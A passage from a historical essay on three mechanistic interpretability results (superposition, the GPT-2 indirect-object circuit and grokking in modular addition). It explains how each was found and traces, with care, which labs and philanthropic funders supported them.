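The idea of superposition predates 2022. The September 2022 version of "Toy Models of Superposition" traced it to work on polysemantic neurons. A later version names research by Sanjeev Arora and others as the earliest known reference for artificial networks, but the September version did not cite it. Arora and others studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses, such as "bank", might be a sum of separate vectors, one for each sense. They then described many sparse "atoms of discourse" stored in superposition, and Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of embedding.

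The mathematics has older roots. Compressed sensing, on which David Donoho published an influential paper in 2006, is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Recovering a list of n numbers, of which at most k are not zero, takes a number of measurements m that grows at least in proportion to

k · log(n/k)

Elhage and colleagues used this result to calculate an upper limit on how much their toy network could store. If each feature is present a fixed share of the time, k grows with n, so the number of features can grow only in proportion to m, not exponentially as the result first seems to allow. The limit is still high when features are very rare. Piotr Indyk, who helped prove the version of the bound the paper uses, was one of three researchers who advised the team on how its results related to their fields.

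In compressed sensing, researchers know how the measurements combine the original numbers. Sparse coding is the harder problem of finding both the combination and the sparse numbers behind it. Barez and colleagues cite 1996 work by Olshausen and Field as one of the sources of sparse coding. Neuroscientists usually treat biological neurons as a sparse code for what an animal sees. Interpretability researchers instead treat an artificial network's neurons as the data and use sparse autoencoders to look for a sparse code behind them.

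### The authors and their employers

"Toy Models of Superposition" has sixteen authors and gives two affiliations, Anthropic and Harvard, without matching them to names. The Harvard author is almost certainly Wattenberg, since later grant records describe him as a professor there. The acknowledgments thank dozens of Anthropic colleagues for advice and support but do not name a funder.

According to the contribution statement, Olah suggested the basic model and Nelson Elhage ran the experiments on it. Olah also ran the trained half of the phase-change study with Elhage's help, and Elhage and Schiefer discovered the geometry of equally important features. All three worked at Anthropic. The paper lists Wattenberg as a core research contributor. He introduced the comparison of exact losses that explains the phase change, did the first study of how correlated features arrange themselves, and helped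 write the paper.

The networks were tiny, and Anthropic released a notebook that readers can use to reproduce some of the main diagrams. Salaries must have been by far the largest cost, and Anthropic employed nearly everyone who did the work. Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of it from an early draft, which gave Elhage and colleagues more confidence in the results and a better understanding of the phase change. These researchers helped by checking the work and giving advice, not by paying for the original research.

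Another author, Roger Grosse, is very probably the Toronto professor of that name among Open Philanthropy's interpretability grantees of April 2022, so the money could have arrived in time to support the paper. But nothing connects the grant to the paper, which does not list Toronto as an affiliation and credits Grosse only with editing and taking part in discussions of the theory.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's investment

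Anthropic had much more money when the paper came out than when it published its work on induction heads. Its second funding round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, raised $580 million, more than four times as much as the first. Anthropic announced the round on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). The other investors named in the company's announcement were Caroline Ellison, Jim McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, but it does not give individual amounts.

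The paper appeared on 14 September, four and a half months later. Some of the new money could therefore have paid salaries while the team finished the work, but no one can say how much, because a company doesn't keep each investor's money separate. The team must have done the main experiments some time before September, because the outside researchers replicated them from a draft.

Anthropic had other plans for most of the money. It said the round would help it build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of computationally intensive models, whereas the toy networks needed hardly any computing. The company already had about 40 staff when it announced the round and had paid for its earlier interpretability research without Bankman-Fried's money, so it could probably have afforded this paper without his money too.

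Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, bought shares in Anthropic, as Tallinn had in the first round. Neither investment was a charitable grant, and Anthropic does not list the FTX Future Fund among the investors. The dates are far from enough to show that Bankman-Fried funded the superposition paper.

### Harvard's grants came afterwards

Wattenberg later received philanthropic money for interpretability. Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* records a $1 million grant awarded in January 2024, sixteen months after the paper. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, to be paid over two years, for research led by Wattenberg and his Harvard colleague Fernanda Viégas. They planned to study a different subject, whether language models develop internal models of the user and of themselves.

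The Longtermism Fund gave the same two professors a smaller grant of $110,000, mainly for a computing cluster and for hiring graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. In its account of the grant, Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages effective giving, calls "Toy Models of Superposition" a foundational project and Wattenberg a key contributor to it, so this grant also came after the paper. Longview Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, had looked at the professors' track record, so the paper may well have helped them get the money.

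Giving What We Can's account also attributes much of OpenAI's difficulty in explaining GPT-2's neurons to superposition. Researchers found reasonably clear explanations for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons. Superposition is a plausible cause, but the toy models can't establish it, and the method that produced the explanations may have missed some neurons with a clear meaning.

Anthropic paid for most of the work from its lab budget. This is *inferred* from the affiliations and the contribution statement, and there is little reason to doubt it. Academic funds probably covered Wattenberg's part through his Harvard salary. This is also *inferred*, but on much thinner evidence, since Anthropic could have paid him for some of his time. It is *not established* whether any philanthropic grant supported the paper, and the two known grants to Wattenberg and Viégas came too late to have done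 so. OpenAI contributed indirectly by funding the earlier Circuits work, which is *inferred* from Olah's position there in 2020. The paper also relied on decades of research in mathematics and neuroscience, whose funders are *not established*.

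## The indirect-object-identification circuit

The researchers who built the toy networks knew which features to look for because they had made them up. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model trained on ordinary text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) nevertheless tried to explain how a real language model performs a natural task, from the input to the answer. They chose GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and gave it unfinished sentences to complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

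The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple recipe gives the right answer: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues picked the task partly because it has such a recipe, which may make it easier to explain than most of what a language model does.

They generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 English first names, and measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Here

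logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference between the right name and the other name was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since many other words can follow "to".

### From the second "John" to "Mary"

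The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (18%), grouped into seven classes. Each class matters only at particular places in the sentence, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

The process starts at the second "John". Three duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and add information about its position to the residual stream. Four induction heads produce the same information by a longer route. With the help of two previous-token heads, they attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Normally an induction head would make "went" a more likely next token, but in this circuit later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce the pointer.

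Next, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the final "to", where the model predicts the next token. They attend from "to" to the second "John" and alter the name-mover heads' queries, which determine what those heads attend to. As a result, the three name-mover heads attend little to either "John". They put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

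The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the place where it first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered sentences. In some the names were different, in others the order of the names was reversed, and in others both had changed. The results roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

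P is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the information about the name is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. In the formula, position matters more than the name. Reversing both, which required changing only four heads, made the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The formula gives −3.30 for this case, and the measured value was −3.16.

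Two heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its score instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, because a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training.

The remaining eight heads are backups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads in the last layers had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues chose the eight with the largest effects among those not already in another class, and the cut-off was arbitrary. Four closely resemble ordinary name movers, and the other four behave in more varied ways that the paper describes only briefly.

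### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the answer. At each step they needed to know which heads directly affected a part of the model they had already identified. Simply changing a head's output doesn't show this, because the change may reach that part through several other heads. Path patching, the method they introduced, blocks these indirect routes. To test whether a head h directly affects a later part r of the model, one proceeds as follows:

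1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give h its activation from the altered sentence. Hold every other attention head at its original value, let the MLPs recompute, and save the value that r would now have.
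3. Run the original sentence once more with this saved value inserted at r, and let everything after r respond normally.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

No name occurs twice in the altered sentence, so it doesn't indicate which person is the recipient. If the logit difference falls sharply, h was passing r information needed for the task. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

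They first took r to be the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. Only a few heads had a large direct effect. Patching three of them, the name movers, lowered the logit difference, while patching two others, the negative name movers, raised it. They then took r to be the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing back another step, they found the duplicate-token and induction heads, and then the previous-token heads that the induction heads rely on.

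Path patching shows that a head matters, but researchers still have to work out what it does. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose scores rose most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for other classes of head is weaker. The researchers didn't have time for some of the checks they wanted to make on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

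### What the circuit leaves out

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is who. The circuit alone still reached a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

A high score on this test is easier to get than it sounds. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, although it leaves out parts that the model uses. The researchers therefore added a test of completeness. If F is the mean logit difference, one removes the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model and calculates

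gap(K) = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

If the circuit contains everything the model relies on, the gap should be small for every K. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst case by adding one head to K at a time, they found a gap of 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (unrelated to the earlier 87%). The smaller circuit had similar worst-case gaps, so the full circuit was not clearly better on this hardest test.

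The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what the circuit was missing. They also left all the MLPs running. Removing any one MLP layer after the first made little difference, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore measures what the chosen heads can do with the help of unexplained MLPs.

The account did make one useful prediction, that repeating "Mary" should cause errors if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. Still, the test supports the basic mechanism, which is better established than the claim that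 these 26 heads are all that matter.

### Redwood's donors

All five authors list Redwood Research as an affiliation, and Jacob Steinhardt also lists the University of California, Berkeley. In the acknowledgments, the authors thank eleven people for feedback, including Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, but name no funder. The paper also has no contribution statement, so attributing the funding depends on where Redwood got its money.

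Redwood is a non-profit that started in 2021. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it that year, worth $9.42 million in total, and in August 2022 added $10.7 million over 18 months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $1.3 million. Open Philanthropy provided 94% of the combined total of roughly $21.4 million. The FTX Future Fund also awarded Redwood $6.6 million, but Redwood never received it.

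The 2021 grants clearly came in time for the paper. The August 2022 grant could have paid for the last stage, since the bibliography shows that the authors were still consulting sources on 15 September. Most of the 18 months covered by that grant came after that date.

All the Open Philanthropy money was general support, and much of it had nothing to do with GPT-2. Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy's page *Constellation*, people from roughly 20 organisations used the office, including some of the foundation's own staff. The page lists a separate $3 million for the office in June 2023, too late to have funded the paper. But the earlier grants also paid for the office, which Nate Thomas has said accounted for around a third of the $20 million.

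That leaves more than $13 million for Redwood itself, which also spent it on other projects, such as training a text classifier to withstand deliberately difficult examples. Critics have disputed whether Redwood's research was worth its budget, but the cost of this paper is unknown. An estimate would require knowing how many months each author spent on it, what Redwood paid them, and the paper's share of computing and overheads. GPT-2 small was a modest model by 2022 standards, so salaries were probably the main expense.

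Charitable donors very probably funded the authors' salaries, since they provided almost all of Redwood's known income in this period. The amount is much less clear. Steinhardt was a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood part-time, so the university may well have paid for some of his work on the paper.

The "Kevin Wang" in the early copy of Open Philanthropy's April 2022 awards may be the paper's first author, and an April award would have come early enough to fund the work. But the paper lists Wang's affiliation as Redwood, and even if he is the same person, the award could have been for something else.

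### OpenAI's model and Anthropic's methods

OpenAI supported this work indirectly by building GPT-2 and releasing it in 2019, so Redwood did not have to train its own language model.

Some of that support might have come from the same foundation. OpenAI developed GPT-2 during the years covered by Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, but that grant was also general support, so nobody can trace any of it to the model.

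Anthropic did not pay for the work that found the circuit, but its earlier research, funded from its own lab budget, made the circuit easier to find. Wang and colleagues took the separation of each head into QK and OV matrices from the company's 2021 paper and used the tests from its 2022 paper to identify induction heads.

### Arthur Conmy's $52,000

The negative name movers were the strangest part of the circuit because they seemed to make the model worse at its task. Arthur Conmy, the paper's third author, kept studying them after he left Redwood, and was investigating why models have such heads when he applied for a grant. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Arthur Conmy*, he received $52,000 in July 2023 for six months of interpretability research with Neel Nanda. The fund says its grantmakers made the award while working for the Long-Term Future Fund, and that they had been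 particularly impressed by some of his earlier research, such as the circuit paper.

According to the record, the grant led to a paper, probably *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, October 2023). *Copy Suppression* explains the stronger of the two negative heads, head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero). In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict that "love" will come again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. It does this whenever earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, such as "Mary" in the original task. This behavior seemed harmful in that task, but it usually improves the model's predictions.

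McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the result with removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

share explained = 1 − D(only suppression left) / D(head's effect removed)

D measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the untouched model, averaged over ordinary web text. The share was 76.9%. This test is much broader than the original paper's, which used only sentences from 15 templates. However, it concerns just one head, and McDougall and colleagues do not know why such heads develop.

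Copy suppression also explains part of the backup effect. When a researcher knocks out the name movers, fewer parts of the model predict "Mary", so the negative heads have less to suppress. By this measure, the two negative heads account for 39% of the recovery. The backup heads work differently, in a way McDougall and colleagues only partly understand. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the backup effect came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. But a weaker form of copy suppression also appears in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for that part of the effect.

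In their acknowledgments, McDougall and colleagues thank the summer 2023 round of MATS, then called SERI MATS, for "funding and mentorship". They also thank the London Initiative for Safe AI for a place to work, and the Center for AI Safety for computing time that Cody Rushing used. They don't mention the Long-Term Future Fund or its $52,000 grant to Conmy, and the grant record doesn't mention MATS.

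The two accounts are compatible, because Conmy could have had a stipend and a grant for the same months or different ones. The support from MATS is stated, while support from the Long-Term Future Fund is inferred from the topic, the date and the recipient. The inference is strong because the fund says that a paper came out of the grant. Google DeepMind probably contributed something too, since Nanda, the main supervisor, worked there, and Thomas McGrath did part of his work there, though he is listed as an independent author.

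None of this money paid for the original work on the circuit. The paper came before Conmy's grant and helped him get it, just as the superposition paper may have helped Martin Wattenberg get his.

### The task in 2026

GPT-2 small is now far behind current models, but researchers still use Redwood's task because they know it so well that it is convenient for trying out new methods.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran 300 sentences through GPT-2 small on a laptop. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object being given was "the keys", compared with 19 of the 255 with the seven other objects. In each of four further samples, the failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75%.

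Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured an overall accuracy of 79.7%, which doesn't contradict the 99.3% in the original paper because the two papers defined accuracy differently. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the right name to be the first word the model produced, so a continuation such as "the" would count as a failure even if the model scored "Mary" higher than "John". Their result shows that an average over many templates can hide large differences between them, but it doesn't refute the circuit.

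The pair first suspected a feature that responds to cryptographic keys and was far more active on the failed sentences. When they removed it, accuracy on the sentences about keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature apparently did not cause the failures.

Other researchers use the circuit as an answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that designs its own experiments and describes what each head does. They compared its descriptions with published ones for six tasks. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they used 18 heads in six classes, which matches the original circuit without its backup heads.

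Haklay and colleagues also tested the published classes without relying on anyone's descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their QK or OV matrices should hardly change the model's predictions. They used the effects of such swaps to score how well each grouping fits the heads, from −1 to 1. The published classes scored 0.21 and random groupings scored −0.28. This is fair independent evidence that the classes reflect something in the model, though 0.21 is far from a clean separation.

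According to the paper's acknowledgments, four of its eight authors received support from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation had supplied most of Redwood's income and was still supporting work on Redwood's circuit more than three years later, alongside the Israel Science Foundation, the European Union and several American funders.

### A credit to the wrong organisation

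Haklay and colleagues worried that their system might already have the answers, so they asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit without giving it web access. It listed most of the heads, with their layers and numbers, and credited Wang and colleagues.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which served as the judge in the experiment, answered a similar question less accurately. It attributed the circuit to "the Anthropic 'A Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2' work". Anthropic did not produce the circuit, and the title is a garbled version of Redwood's subtitle. GPT-5 also named only one of the four S-inhibition heads correctly, and it described the negative name mover in layer 10 as lowering the score of "John", when that head lowers the score of "Mary".

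This single answer is little evidence of how often GPT-5 makes the mistake. A person who knew the field only loosely might make the same guess, because the circuit paper uses Anthropic's terms, cites its work throughout and studies the same kind of component, and Anthropic is much better known than Redwood. The error is serious for a history of funding because it presents a project that ran on donations as one that a company paid for from its own budget.

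Redwood Research employed or engaged all five of the paper's authors and paid for most of the work directly (*inferred* from their affiliations). The money was very probably philanthropic, and most of it probably came from Open Philanthropy (both *inferred* from Redwood's known income), but no particular grant can be matched to the paper. Academic funds may have covered part of Steinhardt's time (*inferred* from his post at Berkeley, on thin evidence). Whether an April 2022 award supported Kevin Wang is *not established*. OpenAI supported the work indirectly by training and releasing GPT-2 (*inferred* from the model's origin).

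## Grokking and the reverse-engineering of modular addition

While Redwood was still working on its circuit, Neel Nanda published an account of how a much smaller transformer adds numbers. The network had a single layer and did only one task, so Nanda could explain most of what happened in its MLP, whereas Wang and colleagues left GPT-2 small's MLPs unexplained. Nanda had co-written Anthropic's two papers on induction heads, but by the time he published this account he had left the company and was an independent researcher.

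The network's task was modular addition. It received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37.

### Generalising long after memorising

In January 2022, Alethea Power and others at OpenAI reported that small transformers trained on tasks like this one can show a pattern they called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on all others. If training continues on the same examples for long enough, the network suddenly starts to get the unseen ones right.

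In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

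Before that, the network did worse than random guessing on pairs it hadn't been trained on. Nanda explained why in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A network that can't work out the answer should give all 113 possibilities the same probability. This one got every training pair right, so its training never pushed it to spread probability across several answers, and it gave high probability to wrong answers on the other pairs.

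### Adding by turning a circle

The trained network represents numbers as rotations. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. Together they make 450°, which is a full circle plus 90°. The full circle returns to the start, so the result is 3 o'clock, which matches the remainder when 15 is divided by 12.

The network can't turn a dial, but it can store an angle as its cosine and sine. For addition modulo 113 it uses angles that are multiples of

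w = 2πk / 113

where k is a whole number called the frequency. The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output matrices turn the result back by the angle wc:
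 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) · sin(wc)
4. The network adds up these values for several frequencies, which gives the logit of c.

A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, 7 becomes the pair (−0.87, −0.5) and 8 becomes (−0.5, −0.87). Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the angle is again 90°. In step 3, 3 o'clock scores 1, 2 and 4 o'clock score 0.87, and 9 o'clock scores −1.

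With one frequency, the right answer leads by only 0.13. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, at which each hour is a turn of 150°, increases the lead to 1. The right answer scores 1 again, for a total of 2, but its two neighbours score −0.87, so their totals fall to 0. The closest rivals are now 1 and 5 o'clock, each with a total of 1.

With 113 numbers the problem is much worse, because at any single frequency the right answer leads by only 0.0015. The network that Nanda and his co-authors studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had the same weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next-highest answer about 2.6. The choice of frequencies seems arbitrary, and networks that start from different random numbers end up with different ones.

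Step 2 is the hard part for a network. Multiplying by a matrix only produces weighted sums, but the formulas need products such as cos(wa) · cos(wb). Attention can supply some of them, because a head multiplies what it reads by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. Nanda was surprised to find that the ReLU in the MLP supplies products too. For two angles u and v,

ReLU(0.5 + cos u + cos v) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos u + 0.695 cos v + 0.43 cos u · cos v

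The last term is the product the network needs. The terms that depend on only one of the two numbers cancel out when the output matrix adds up many neurons.

### How well the explanation fits

Nanda found this algorithm by studying patterns in the network rather than by looking for signs of it. Following an observation by his co-author Tom Lieberum, he noticed that activations all over the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. He then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a repeating pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 available frequencies were prominent in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five of these. A network that worked in some other way would probably have needed many more.

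The map from neurons to logits closely fits this account. It can be rebuilt from ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55%. When Nanda and colleagues measured the MLP's activity along these directions, the formulas for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

The individual neurons fit less closely. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 85%, a simple formula with waves of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values and left the other 79 neurons alone, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

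The group also removed parts of the computation to test whether the network's answers depended on them, since a close fit alone could be a coincidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%, because they were noise. When the group instead removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113) from guessing at random.

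This is much stronger evidence than Wang and colleagues had for their indirect-object circuit, which performed worse on its own than the full model did. Here, the part of the network that the theory describes performs better on its own than the whole network. But the task was far easier to explain, because each input has exactly one right answer, the network has one layer, and mathematicians already had the formulas. Nanda has since written that people overrate both the algorithm and the findings about grokking. He thinks the main contribution was showing that one can fully reverse-engineer a trained network at all, although he adds that he did not understand every detail even of this one.

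### Three phases of training

Knowing the final algorithm made it possible to go back and look for it in earlier versions of the network. Nanda and his co-authors used two measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when one keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits. It falls as the rotation algorithm improves.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when one removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive this, so the excluded loss stays low as long as the network relies on memory.

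These measures split training into three phases. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. The excluded loss fell together with the ordinary training loss, and the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was not yet using the key frequencies.

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network was building the rotation algorithm and relying less on memory, a phase the group called circuit formation. The loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the unseen ones, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall.

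The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came in the cleanup phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The algorithm had formed by then, but the network's results on unseen pairs stayed poor until it shed what remained of the memorised answers, which had been adding noise.

Weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's parameters during training, probably drives both changes. The rotation algorithm gets the right answers with smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok this task, and with less weight decay they took much longer. Ziming Liu and colleagues at MIT had seen the same delay in simpler models. The amount of data also matters. With enough training pairs, the network learned the general solution directly, with no long gap between memorising and generalising.

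The gradual change counts against Beren Millidge's suggestion that training wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it happens on one that also works for other data. If that fully explained grokking, the key frequencies should not have become steadily more important over thousands of epochs before the improvement on unseen pairs. The evidence is weaker on whether weight decay is always the cause. Vimal Thilak and others have argued that grokking can occur without any explicit penalty of this kind, through an instability in the training method, and the modular-addition experiments can't rule that out for other tasks.

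For AI safety, the hope was that such measures might give warning before a model suddenly acquires a new ability, but these two can't do that yet. Researchers must finish training the model and work out its algorithm before they know which frequencies to measure, and even then the measures don't predict when the jump will come. They also apply to only one kind of task. Nanda and his co-authors suggest finding measures that don't depend on the task and automating the analysis, which took them a lot of manual work.

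### A funder in the first write-up

The paper came out in January 2023 with five authors. Nanda, Lieberum and Jess Smith listed themselves as independent researchers, and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt listed the University of California, Berkeley. The authors thank dozens of people for feedback but do not name a funder.

According to the contribution statement, Nanda did most of the research. He worked out the algorithm, devised the restricted and excluded losses, and found the three phases. Lieberum had built the minimal version of the network and noticed the repeating patterns. Chan repeated the analysis on other networks and did much of the technical writing. Smith ran experiments with different settings, and Steinhardt edited the text and suggested presenting the results as progress measures. Whoever supported Nanda therefore paid for the largest share of the work.

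Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $70,000 to Nanda for his independent research on interpretability, but this money did not pay for the discovery. The grant dates from January 2023, the month the paper appeared, and Nanda had already published the algorithm and most of the supporting evidence in August 2022. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant doesn't mention repaying past costs.

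In the acknowledgments of that first version, from August 2022, Nanda credited the FTX regrantor programme with supporting the project. The credit is missing from the paper, which came out two months after FTX collapsed. The authors do not explain the omission, which could have an ordinary reason, such as the grant having covered only the earlier stage. Someone who relied on the published paper alone would have to grade Nanda's funding as "not established", and someone who also checked the grant databases might wrongly credit Open Philanthropy.

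In a June update, FTX Future Fund (2022) describes regranting as one of the two main funding models it had tested so far, along with an open call for applications. Under regranting, the fund gave other people the authority to award some of its money. According to Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a blog post by someone who received such a grant, these regrantors acted on their own initiative with limited oversight from FTX. Many independent AI safety researchers got money this way.

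The dates are consistent with this. In August 2022, six months after the fund opened, Nanda wrote in *Interlude*, a short post on his website, that he had left Anthropic "a few months ago" and had since been taking time off and doing some independent research. He described the grokking work as his first set of interesting results.

Nanda's one-line credit to FTX omits the amount, the dates, the regrantor's name and whether Lieberum received any of the money. Nanda has also said that he really started the project because he was on holiday and the problem fascinated him. He may therefore have lived on savings for the first few weeks and received the grant later, but he hasn't described his 2022 income in enough detail to settle this.

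Prosecutors accused Sam Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). He denied it, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. The fund's staff had resigned on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Some university researchers never got the money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to. Nanda's support still counts as a philanthropic grant, wherever FTX got the money.

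### What Nanda brought from Anthropic

In the paper, Nanda thanks Anthropic's interpretability team, especially Chris Olah, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". There are good reasons to believe him, although authors are often generous in acknowledgments and the claim can't be tested.

The methods came from papers Nanda had helped to write at Anthropic, and the question had a precedent there. He and his co-authors followed Elhage and colleagues in describing and analysing the network. Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads form abruptly during training, and Nanda's original write-up treats grokking as another such sudden change. In one experiment, he made a network grok a task that requires it to continue repeated sequences, as an induction head does.

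The algorithm, however, did not depend on Anthropic. In the AXRP interview, Nanda mentioned that a DeepMind researcher had come up with it independently, which he took as a sign that people working on the problem would tend to reach the same answer. If so, someone would probably have found the rotations before long. Nanda's statement is therefore more believable as a claim about his own investigation than about the result.

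Anthropic supported this work indirectly, through mentorship. It paid Nanda a salary while he learned the methods and paid Olah while he taught them, but it did not pay for the months in which Nanda applied them to addition. Calling the result the work of independent researchers is accurate but leaves out an expensive part of their preparation. A newcomer with the same grant but no time at Anthropic would have had a much harder job.

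Other organisations helped in smaller ways. OpenAI employed Power and colleagues when they discovered grokking, the phenomenon Nanda set out to explain. The Schelling Residency gave Nanda a place to work while he wrote up the results, but he mentions no money from it.

### Redwood's budget and a few weeks of work

In the AXRP interview, Nanda said he stared at the network's parameters for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, then spent another week or two refining it. The network was small enough to study in an online notebook, so computing must have cost very little. Some of Redwood's critics said it paid its junior and mid-level engineers between $150,000 and $250,000 a year. Even at the top of that range, three and a half weeks of work would cost about $17,000.

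Those critics, an anonymous group that included two AI safety researchers, made a similar comparison in March 2023. Redwood had received just over $21 million, and they thought its output was underwhelming for that amount. They were impressed by the paper on indirect-object identification, but no more than by the grokking paper, which they described as mainly the work of two independent researchers. They also cited a paper by two PhD students on finding knowledge in a language model without labelled data. They acknowledged that they had picked some of the best work from outside Redwood, but considered this fair because they had picked Redwood's best work too.

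One reader replied that even if Redwood's best paper is about as good as Nanda's, and Nanda's was cheap, it doesn't follow that Redwood's should have been cheap or that Open Philanthropy should have kept its money. To show that, the critics would have to describe how someone could have got better research for $20 million. Good research may depend on things that money can't reliably buy. Sometimes a funder finds a talented person who needs very little, and sometimes a result of the same quality costs millions. An institution can also grow in a way that a series of grants to individuals can't.

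The critics replied that they estimated Redwood could have produced the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years, with more experienced staff and less hiring before it had settled on a research plan. On the separate question of whether Open Philanthropy should have provided so much, they named other non-profits and university groups that could have used some of the money.

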